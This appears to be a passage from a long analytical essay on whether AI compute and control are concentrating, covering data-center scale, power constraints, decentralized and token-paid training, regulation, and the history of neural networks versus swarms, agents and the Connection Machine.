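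Much of the money goes into a few very large sites. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta has the computing power of 769,000 H100 chips, uses 636 megawatts for its computers and cost $24.1 billion. Since 2024, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months, or more than tripled each year, while the amount of computing power the world adds each quarter has grown more slowly, by about 2.5 times a year (Epoch AI). In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the record to pass a million H100 equivalents within weeks, and it lists a Meta site in Louisiana that should reach 3.7 million in 2028.

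Even so, the largest site in December 2025 had less than 2% of the world's AI computing power. The hardware is already spread across many sites, but its ownership is far more concentrated.

This spending may not last. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending at five large technology companies was growing by 70% a year, while the cash from their operations was growing by 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash around the third quarter. Alphabet and Meta were not expected to reach that point until 2027, but both spent more cash than they received in the third quarter, as did Amazon and SpaceX. The five companies were still profitable, because companies deduct the cost of a data center from their profits gradually over its life.

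On October 30, worries about this spending and a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel cut the value of the companies in the Nasdaq 100 by more than $1 trillion. A longer crash could slow centralized training, but it probably wouldn't move the chips to small owners. Companies with other income can wait out a crash and buy equipment cheaply from those that fail. The dot-com crash closed Webmind, while Amazon survived and later built its cloud.

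### Ten gigawatts on 23 sites

Electricity may be harder to find than money. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports projections that the largest training clusters will need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the largest power plant in the United States can produce. The head of NextEra, the country's largest utility, said some places could readily supply one gigawatt but five would "take some work".

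Epoch AI designed a cluster that would use spare capacity at existing power plants. Some gas plants run only when demand peaks, and one in Maryland produces just 2% of what it could over a year. The design puts data centers next to 23 such plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and joins them with 4,800 kilometers of fiber-optic cable. The owners of these plants might not agree to take part, but the spare power exists.

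Together the sites could hold about 3.7 million chips and, in 100 days, do a training run 100 times as large as Grok 4's. Epoch AI imagined a model with 72 trillion parameters that trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. The sites synchronize after every batch, as in ordinary training, so the design doesn't depend on methods such as DiLoCo. Whether it works depends on how long synchronization takes:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
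|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion per batch | 1.8 million |
| Time for each step | 100 days ÷ 1.8 million | 4.8 seconds |
| Delay due to distance | 4,800 km × 5 microseconds per km | 0.024 seconds |
| Time to send the gradient | 72 trillion numbers × 16 bits ÷ 6 petabits per second | 0.19 seconds |
| Total synchronization time | 0.024 + 0.19 | About 0.22 seconds |

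Synchronization would therefore lengthen the run by less than 5%, or at most five days. The network's capacity of six petabits per second would be about 30 times that of MAREA, a cable across the Atlantic. Laying the fiber would cost about $290 million, at roughly $60,000 per kilometer, and switches would bring the total to about $410 million. That would add about half a percent to the cost of constructing the data centers, which is about $90 billion before another $150 billion for servers.

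Real networks may well cost more. The semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel, quoted in Transformer, said that Microsoft alone had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies. But even $10 billion would be about 4% of the cost of the data centers and servers in Epoch AI's design.

Despite the low cost, Epoch AI expected companies to prefer a single campus wherever they could get enough power. Spreading a run over many sites adds long cables that can fail and makes it harder to save copies of the model and schedule work. Every site needs its own permits and skilled workers, and running fiber across state lines requires permission. A single campus is also safer if training methods change, because it can run any method that works across distant sites, plus methods that need constant communication and work only on a campus. One developer, Crusoe, has designed a site in Wyoming to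 grow from 1.8 gigawatts to 10.

Utilities are often reluctant to build for one huge customer, which might go bankrupt and leave them with equipment nobody needs. A request to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid can take over 55 months. A 10-gigawatt site would use more power than some states, and even the highest-capacity transmission lines in the United States carry only 6 or 7 gigawatts over long distances. Smaller sites can also use spare capacity on the existing grid. One study found that the American grid could support another 76 gigawatts of data centers if they agreed to cut their use for about 22 hours a year. Epoch AI concluded that companies would build single sites of up to about a gigawatt and would prefer to spread their computers across several sites once they needed more than 10.

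### What Microsoft and Google have done

Microsoft started joining sites well before it needed 10 gigawatts. In November 2025, it announced that it had connected its Fairwater site in Atlanta to the one in Wisconsin and to older AI supercomputers (*Infinite scale*, 2025). The two Fairwater sites are about 700 miles apart (GeekWire), so a signal takes at least 6 milliseconds to cross. Microsoft had added 120,000 miles of fiber in a year, and OpenAI and Microsoft's own AI teams use the network (TechInformed).

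Yet Microsoft also packed the chips inside each site closer together. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that the buildings have two stories to shorten delays, although this made it harder to run cables and cooling pipes and to support the weight. Distance matters most for chips that share the work of a single layer of a model, while separate sites can exchange data much less often or run different jobs.

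Google had already trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI, and Nvidia had tested training a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. *Google Explores Distributed AI Training* (Miller, 2026) describes Google's newer method, Decoupled DiLoCo, as a way to use idle chips anywhere in the company's network. Miller expects it to supplement rather than replace the largest clusters, because the most tightly connected training still needs purpose-built sites.

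Power shortages have partly reversed the concentration of hardware, and could reverse it further, but they have not reduced the concentration of control. Using many sites lets the largest companies keep growing when no single place can supply enough electricity.

### Could small owners catch up?

Supporters of decentralized training think independent contributors can challenge these companies. In *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, Brukhman (2026) calls these contributors' networks a third competitor alongside the United States and China, and argues that they are closing the gap faster than either country.

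In December 2025, the growth rates supported him. Epoch AI estimated that training runs over the internet, though still about 1,000 times smaller than frontier ones, had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the frontier. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink to a quarter of its size every year and close in about five years. (Epoch AI's own figure was five and a half.)

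Covenant-72B, the largest run reported by March 2026, was well below this trend. It used eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, which finished 16 months earlier. That is growth of about 4.8 times a year, no faster than growth at the frontier. Returning to the trend by December 2026 would have required completing a run of about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than nine times the size of Covenant-72B. But two runs are weak evidence of a growth rate, and one well-funded project could change this estimate.

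Growing 20-fold a year is easier when a field is tiny, so Epoch AI also estimated how large such networks could become. At its peak speed, Folding@home could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, enough to train a model like GPT-4 but only 4% of what Grok 4 used. The Bitcoin network is much larger. Epoch AI valued its equipment at about $30 billion by multiplying the network's speed by one mining company's cost of adding capacity. The same money would buy a one-gigawatt AI data center, which could do a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times the size of Grok 4's.

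Epoch AI concluded from these two comparisons that networks for decentralized training could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, though the lower figure may be too high. It also estimated that the most powerful active network, which was training Covenant-72B, ran at more than a third of Folding@home's peak speed. That network was still about 300 times slower than a frontier data center. Epoch AI thought it unlikely that decentralized projects would gather enough chips to reach the frontier this decade.

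The Bitcoin comparison shows how much equipment people will buy if they can profit from it, but not how many chips are available for AI training, because Bitcoin machines can only mine. It also suggests that paying people to contribute computers leads to concentration again. People first mined Bitcoin on home computers, but specialized machines in warehouses with cheap electricity soon made home mining unprofitable.

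The one real advantage of idle gaming computers is that somebody has already paid for them. If each draws half a kilowatt and works a sixth as fast as an H100, six of them use about 51 cents of electricity, at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, to do an hour of an H100's work. Renting an H100 for that hour costs about $2. But Epoch AI roughly estimated a sixfold loss of efficiency for 10,000 workers, which would raise the electricity cost to about $3. The owners would also want to be paid, and few gaming cards have enough memory for a large model.

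Such machines are better suited to running a finished model than to training one. Allen and colleagues see particular promise in jobs that can wait, such as summarizing meetings or reviewing documents, because they need few chips at once and don't require computing gradients. Startups already offer to rent gamers' idle computers for running models, but Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* calls their profitability unproven.

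A large company could also use these machines. *Microsoft Patent Proposes Paying Gamers to Let AI Train* (IBTimes UK, November 2026) describes a Microsoft patent for training AI on idle gaming computers, possibly with rewards for the owners. Microsoft could then spread the hardware across thousands of homes and still control the model.

### Paying with tokens

Many decentralized projects pay contributors in tokens, units of a digital currency recorded on a blockchain. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes one network, Psyche, that pools underused hardware for training and coordinates it through the Solana blockchain. Tokens let a project pay strangers in any country before it has sold anything.

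Suppose a network gives out 1,000 tokens in every round of training, and a participant who does 5% of the useful work gets 50. Renting the chips for that round costs $11. If a token sells for 30 cents, the participant receives $15, a profit of $4. If the price falls to 10 cents, the participant receives $5 and has a good reason to leave. The size of the network therefore depends on the price of the token, which can collapse even if training is going well.

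A decentralized network that pays its contributors in tokens also needs people who want to buy them. If customers need tokens to use the model, the tokens can get their value from the business, as a company's shares do. But if anyone can copy the finished model for free, customers can run it elsewhere without buying tokens, and the price depends mainly on speculation. This is why Pluralis Research tries to stop participants from taking a complete copy. To pay contributors reliably, a decentralized network may have to restrict copying, as companies do.

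Payment gives people a reason to cheat. Doing all the work twice, as SETI@home did at first, halves the useful output. A cheaper way is to take a deposit from participants and check only some of their work. Suppose a task pays $11 and costs $10 to do honestly, and the network repeats one task in 20. A cheat who does nothing collects $11 for 19 tasks out of 20, so cheating stops paying only if being caught costs at least $189:

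*0.95 × $11 − 0.05 × $189 = $1, the same as the honest profit*

More frequent checks would allow smaller deposits but waste more computing power. Different chips also round numbers slightly differently, so a checker can't treat every small mismatch as fraud.

Some chips have a sealed area that can certify which program ran, and cryptographers can produce a proof of a calculation that is much quicker to check than redoing the calculation. Allen and colleagues cover both methods. Participants can still lie about things these methods don't test. For example, if a network pays extra for machines with fast connections to one another, the owner of one large computer could list it as many small ones.

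Networks usually advertise a low price for each hour of a chip's time. Allen and colleagues warn that this price can mislead, because slow connections may reduce how much work a chip does in an hour. They found that projects typically did not report the total cost of training, so nobody could tell whether a token network was cheaper than a data center. A cheaper network could attract customers who don't care about decentralization.

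### CrowdGPT and Marin

CrowdGPT, which appeared in late 2026, is closer to the old volunteer projects. Describing the project's first model, Crowd-v1, Vxtzq (2026) sets out a plan for community computing, shared training and an open model. The license lets anyone use, change or sell the model. People who download it can check that nobody has altered or damaged the file, but this doesn't show whether the contributors trained it honestly. The model had 712 downloads in a month, so the project was still very small.

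Marin, another open project, chose to train centrally. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced in September that a foundation set up by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori had donated the computing power for a model with 535 billion parameters. The model is a mixture of experts, a network that sends each token through only some of its parts, so each token uses only 23 billion parameters. Training on 18 trillion tokens of text takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Initial training was due to finish on December 1.

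Marin began at Stanford University in 2024, and the nonprofit Open Athena employs its full-time engineers. Its research is open, so anyone can read the code and experiment records and follow the training live. The team also published a forecast of the model's score, based on runs 300 times smaller.

The table compares Marin with other projects, using the earlier rough estimate that a dollar of rented chip time buys 7 × 10¹⁷ operations. It covers only the final training runs, not salaries or failed experiments.

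| Model | Source of the chips | Training compute | Approximate rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 30 contributors | 6 × 10²² FLOP | $85,000 |
| Covenant-72B | At least 70 participants, paid in tokens | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | $700,000 |
| Marin | One foundation | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $3.5 million |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $700 million |

One donor gave Marin about five times as much computation as all of Covenant-72B's participants supplied together. If the startups in decentralized training had spent their entire $145 million renting a data center, they could have done a training run about a fifth the size of Grok 4's. The startups had other goals and expenses, but these comparisons suggest that raising money and training in one place is the better route for anyone who mainly wants a powerful open model.

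Marin is vulnerable because it depends on donors. Google donated the chips for Marin's earlier models, and the Huangs' fortune comes from selling chips to the companies that dominate AI. If the gifts stopped, Marin would have no customers to replace that support. Even with donations, its 535-billion-parameter model took only 1/200 as much computation as Grok 4.

### Laws that rely on large data centers

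Concentration makes AI easier to regulate. Governments can find a building that uses as much power as a city, and they can write rules that apply only to training runs above a certain size. Both approaches work best when a few known companies do all the largest runs.

Writing in Transformer, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz point out that only about a dozen companies own enough data centers to train a frontier model, even if they combine several sites. Governments could track these companies' chip purchases, and large fiber projects are hard to hide. Reinforcement learning could make monitoring harder because it needs less communication and so can run without such large facilities and cables.

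A network of many small owners is harder to regulate. Kryś and colleagues warn that a fully decentralized network might have no operator to hold responsible and no obvious way to shut down a dangerous model. Epoch AI adds that rules based on large data centers can't cover models that people can train without one. Those models are far behind the frontier today, but they will become more capable as chips and training methods improve.

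Law can also affect which approach wins. Strict rules or slow permits for large sites would make smaller ones more attractive. Privacy is another reason to disperse training, because hospitals and other organizations might let a model learn from their records if the data never left their own computers. Kryś and colleagues think this could give decentralized training a real advantage. But large companies can more easily bear the cost of complying with complicated rules, and governments could restrict networks that nobody can switch off. Chip export controls still matter, because low-communication methods don't reduce the number of chips that training needs.

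## Was the outcome inevitable?

Neural networks first got ahead without the budgets that now let a few companies outspend every rival. AlexNet needed only two gaming cards. One view is that neural networks were lucky, because the right chips existed thanks to video games, and with different chips another approach might have won. The opposite view is that neural networks would have won eventually, because they had a general way to learn and the distributed programs did not.

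The evidence so far suggests that luck had a large effect on when neural networks won, but a much smaller one on whether they would beat swarms and agent societies.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker makes the best-known case for luck in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), arguing that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals.

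Hooker's main example is neural networks. Researchers had backpropagation and networks for recognizing images by the 1980s, but deep networks were not widely accepted until about three decades later. Hooker blames the processors of the time, which ran instructions largely one at a time and often waited for data from memory. A layer that turns 1,000 numbers into 1,000 others needs a million multiplications, none of which depends on another. Graphics chips can do thousands of these at once because engineers designed them to compute the colors of many pixels in parallel.

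Hooker warns that the same chips could now hold back other ideas. Capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to better recognize objects seen from different angles, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips built for multiplying matrices. Developing a new kind of chip took two or three years and $30 million to $80 million, a lot to risk on an unproven idea.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the warning to language models. It suggests that chips tuned for transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, which starts with noise and refines a whole passage at once. The example now looks weaker, because Google and the startup Inception both presented diffusion language models in 2025. But these models also rely on matrix multiplication, so they show only that current chips leave room for other ideas that use it.

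A swarm is a worse fit for GPUs. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second when it multiplies matrices, but only 67 trillion in ordinary arithmetic. It also runs its calculations in groups of 32 that must follow the same instruction. If the 32 simulated ants in a group are doing four different things, the chip handles these one after another and can take four times as long. Together, the two limits cut its speed by a factor of about 60, to 17 trillion operations per second.

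Even so, that one chip would have ranked second in peak speed among the supercomputers of late 2002, behind Japan's Earth Simulator, although supercomputers are rated on more precise arithmetic. Swarm researchers can now easily afford far more computing power than they had in the 1990s, so unsuitable chips are a poor explanation for the lack of a breakthrough.

Success also encourages companies to build hardware for the approach that succeeded. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers and chip design influence each other. Google began using its own chips for neural networks in 2015, three years after AlexNet. Luck therefore mattered most before the first big success, when no company had a reason to build chips for neural networks.

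### How neural networks came back

Supporters of the second view can point out that neural networks won while they were out of favor. According to *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), the "symbolic" camp, which programmed computers with explicit facts and rules, long mocked and ostracized neural network researchers. The paper uses citations to track each camp's influence over time, drawing on 106,278 publications from the neural-network side and 65,522 from the symbolic side. It also maps the 100 authors cited most often in papers that mention artificial intelligence. These authors form two tight clusters because papers tended to cite authors from the same camp together.

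Hostility to neural networks lasted into the early 2010s, when the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

Cardon and colleagues credit the comeback of neural networks to huge collections of data and far more computing power. These let researchers revive an idea from the cybernetics of the 1940s and 1950s, that a machine should adjust itself to the world instead of following hand-written rules. Public contests probably helped too. ImageNet scored every entry on the same pictures, so a judge's dislike of neural networks could not lower AlexNet's score.

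Distributed approaches were more fashionable than neural networks in the late 1990s. *Wired*'s executive editor promoted swarms, a *Wall Street Journal* column brought investors to Webmind, and DARPA funded software agents. Volunteer networks such as SETI@home also offered huge numbers of separate computers, the hardware that suited distributed approaches best. These approaches arguably had suitable hardware before neural networks did, but they had no general learning method to run on it.

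A believer in distributed intelligence could reply that neural networks looked just as hopeless in 1995. Hooker notes that the brain learns through decentralized, local changes that nobody understands well. At least one such learning method therefore exists, and researchers may not have discovered it yet. This is a good reason to keep looking, but it does not show that researchers would have found the method by now if history had gone differently.

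### The Connection Machine

In the 1980s, one company built a computer for AI out of tens of thousands of simple processors. Danny Hillis, who studied under Marvin Minsky at MIT, reasoned that the brain can work with slow components because it has so many. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Connection Machine*, the first model, the CM-1, had up to 65,536 processors that each handled one bit at a time. They all carried out the same instruction at once, each on its own data, so control was still centralized.

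Hillis, Minsky and Sheryl Handler started Thinking Machines in 1983 to build the Connection Machine. *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines* (Taubes, 1995) recounts that few AI laboratories could afford the $5 million price. Other scientists had little use for the CM-1, because it could not run Fortran, their standard programming language, and had no hardware for decimal arithmetic. The company sold seven, and DARPA subsidized most of the sales.

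The next model, the CM-2, fixed both problems by adding a decimal processor for every 32 simple ones. Many of its first customers did most of their work on the decimal processors and ignored the simple ones. DARPA had spent $55 million subsidizing sales of Thinking Machines' computers by 1991, when the *Wall Street Journal* exposed the subsidies and the government ended them. The company filed for bankruptcy in August 1994. Taubes also blames bad management, including a lease that cost more than four times as much per square foot as a neighboring company's.

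Experiments from the Connection Machine's time suggest that it suited neural networks fairly well, although Hooker counts it among computers that were designed for logic programming and suited neural networks poorly. In *An Efficient Implementation of the Back-propagation Algorithm on the Connection Machine CM-2* (Zhang, Mckenna and colleagues), a team mostly from Thinking Machines trained a network with 65,536 parameters to clean up noisy pictures of characters. They gave different examples to many copies of the network and synchronized the copies, much as data centers do now. Communication took only about a third of the time.

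Zhang and colleagues measured speed on a machine with a sixteenth of the processors of a full-size CM-2 and scaled up the results. They calculated that a full-size CM-2 could process 40 million connections per second when training a network and 180 million when running one, compared with 50 million for a Cray X-MP supercomputer running a network. Witbrock and Zagha (1989), in *An Implementation of Back-Propagation Learning on GF11, a Large SIMD Parallel Computer*, reported that an experimental IBM computer trained a network at 900 million connections per second on 566 processors.

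These speeds allow a rough estimate of how long AlexNet would have taken. It has about 720 million connections to compute for each picture, and it trained on 1.2 million pictures about 90 times:

*720 million × 1.2 million × 90 = 7.8 × 10¹⁶ connections*

| Hardware | Training speed (connections per second) | Time to train AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| CM-2, 1989 | 40 million | About 60 years |
| IBM GF11, 1989 | 900 million | Nearly 3 years |
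| Two gaming cards, 2012 | About 160 billion | 5 to 6 days |

The estimates for 1989 ignore memory limits and assume that AlexNet would have run as efficiently as the much smaller networks of the time. They fit Hillis's recollections of the Connection Machine in *Danny Hillis interview* (Thiel, 2016). He said it could recognize objects such as a hammer or pliers, but only crudely. He also called graphics chips "little Connection Machines" and said that later hardware ran neural networks "literally thousands of times faster".

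The Connection Machine's history supports the first view on timing. The machine had a small market and relied on DARPA's help with sales, while millions of gamers paid for the development of graphics chips. Without the gamers' spending, affordable hardware for image recognition might have arrived years later. Researchers in 1989 also had no collection of a million labeled photographs like the one later built from images on the web.

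But the case also supports the second view, because a machine made of many simple parts ended up running the same centralized learning method that won later. Hillis himself expected computing to become centralized because, as he put it, "computations want to be near each other". In a 1987 article for *Scientific American*, he wanted to write that people would use big computers on the other side of the country, but the editors found this implausible and would only let him say "in the same city".

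### Agent research after the dot-com crash

The dot-com crash is another possible accident. It ended Webmind, and General Magic closed the year after. If investors had stayed another ten years, agent societies might have had time to mature.

But the crash mainly cut off private money, and public funding continued. DARPA paid for its ontology language until 2006. The European Commission supported Agentcities, which started after the crash, and kept funding AgentLink, a network of European agent researchers, until 2005. In 2002, three meetings merged into one large annual conference on agents. Yet in 2007 Hendler was still asking where all the intelligent agents were.

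Neural networks had much less support in those years. From 2004 they depended partly on a small program that Geoffrey Hinton led for the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, and in 2012 his students won the ImageNet contest. This comparison only moderately favors the second view, because research grants usually pay for prototypes, and a company with ten years of funding might have found uses for agents that academics had no reason to look for.

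### What swarms did with modern chips

If the wrong hardware had held swarms back, they should have improved a lot once researchers ran them on graphics chips. In 2013 José Cecilia and colleagues redesigned ant colony optimization for these chips and made both of its stages more than 20 times as fast. The algorithm could then search more tours in the same time, but it was still being used on the traveling-salesman problem.

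Ray's approach has also been tried again. In 2024 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 random 64-byte programs that could overwrite one another when they interacted. Programs that copied themselves often appeared, although nobody had written one. This is an advance on Tierra, where Ray wrote the first organism himself, but the programs were still tiny and did little except copy themselves.

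Swarm designers made more progress when they used backpropagation. In 2020 Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues at Google trained a grid of cells to grow from a single cell into a picture of a lizard. Every cell follows the same rule, a neural network with about 8,000 parameters, and responds only to its neighbors. After training with damaged pictures, the cells could also regrow missing parts. The robots at Harvard had needed a copy of the picture and a hand-written program. Here backpropagation solved the swarm designer's "inverse" problem of finding a local rule that produces a chosen result, at least for one picture at a time.

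Agents can also learn from interacting with each other. In 2019, OpenAI had neural-network agents play hundreds of millions of games of hide-and-seek. The hiders learned to barricade themselves with boxes, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and the hiders then learned to take the ramps away first. OpenAI had not rewarded them for using tools. Each side's new strategy gave the other a problem that an agent playing alone would not have faced.

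These results support the second view. Better chips made old swarm methods faster, but complex new behavior came mostly from systems trained by backpropagation. The question remains open because nobody has run the soup at anything near Grok 4's scale.

### Has AI research become too narrow?

Even if neural networks won fairly, their success could now be crowding out whatever might replace them. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for signs of this in a database of 1.84 million scientific papers posted online up to August 2020. They picked out the AI papers, sorted their contents into 557 topics, and measured diversity in three ways. One of the measures works like this:

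*diversity = the sum, over all pairs of topics, of (share of one × share of the other × distance between them)*

Two topics are far apart if they seldom appear in the same paper. Suppose a field has two topics, with a distance of 0.8. If each has half of the research, diversity is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.20. If one grows to 90%, diversity falls to 0.07. It falls by about as much if the shares stay equal but the topics become more similar and their distance drops to 0.3.

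Diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in 2017, both by this measure and by a simpler one that ignores distance. The third measure, which counts unusual topics no matter how few people study them, leveled off at a different time. Swarms and agent societies had fallen behind well before 2017, so they can't have lost because research narrowed.

Klinger and colleagues also found that company research covered a narrower range than other research on all three measures. Academics specialized in particle swarms and similar methods, while companies concentrated on subjects such as advertising, recommendations and graphics chips. The difference was less clear when they compared individual organizations and adjusted for how many papers each had published. Only 5 of their 18 estimates showed a statistically clear difference between companies and other organizations, though in all five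 the companies' research was narrower. MIT and Stanford were among the organizations with the narrowest research, alongside Google and Microsoft.

Companies have meanwhile taken over much of the field:

| Industry's share | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New North American AI PhDs who took jobs in industry | 21% (2004) | Almost 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
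| The largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Time at the top of 20 AI benchmarks, alone or with universities | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (from 2020) |

Stanford University's AI Index, which uses a broader list of notable models, put industry's share at nearly 90% in 2024. In 2021, non-defense US government agencies budgeted $1.5 billion for AI, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion.

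Most of this shift also came after neural networks had become dominant, so it is better evidence about the future than about the past. A student can still publish a promising idea for a distributed learning method, but testing it at full scale would probably require a company's chips, and companies prefer ideas that will produce results soon.

### Frey's case for decentralized exploration

In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues that this concentration could stop progress in AI. He thinks centralized systems are good at improving a known technology but bad at finding the next one, when nobody can tell in advance which idea will work. The Soviet Union put the first person in space but then missed the computer revolution, while competing firms in Silicon Valley tried many approaches. By 1980, Japanese autoworkers were 17% more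 productive than American ones, but about two-thirds of Japan's research and development went into better production processes, and the country fell behind when innovation shifted to software.

Frey's evidence from AI is the ARC benchmark, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of colored grids. He writes that language models grew 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024 and still scored about 5%, while program search, which tries many short programs until one fits the examples, passed 20%.

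These figures were out of date before the article appeared in September 2025. OpenAI's o3 model had scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with far more computation. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on a harder version of the test.

Frey is partly right about how this happened. Making models bigger had not been enough, and o3 improved because OpenAI trained it to reason at length. But a large company made that advance, and it took a lot of computation. Outsiders have also contributed. In 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, got 45% on the original test with a small network of 7 million parameters, though it could solve only the kind of puzzle it had trained on.

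Frey wants many independent groups to look for new ideas, which is different from wanting intelligence to come from many interacting parts. The return of neural networks is a good example of what he has in mind. A few academics kept working on an idea that most of their field had dismissed, and they found a better way to train a single network.
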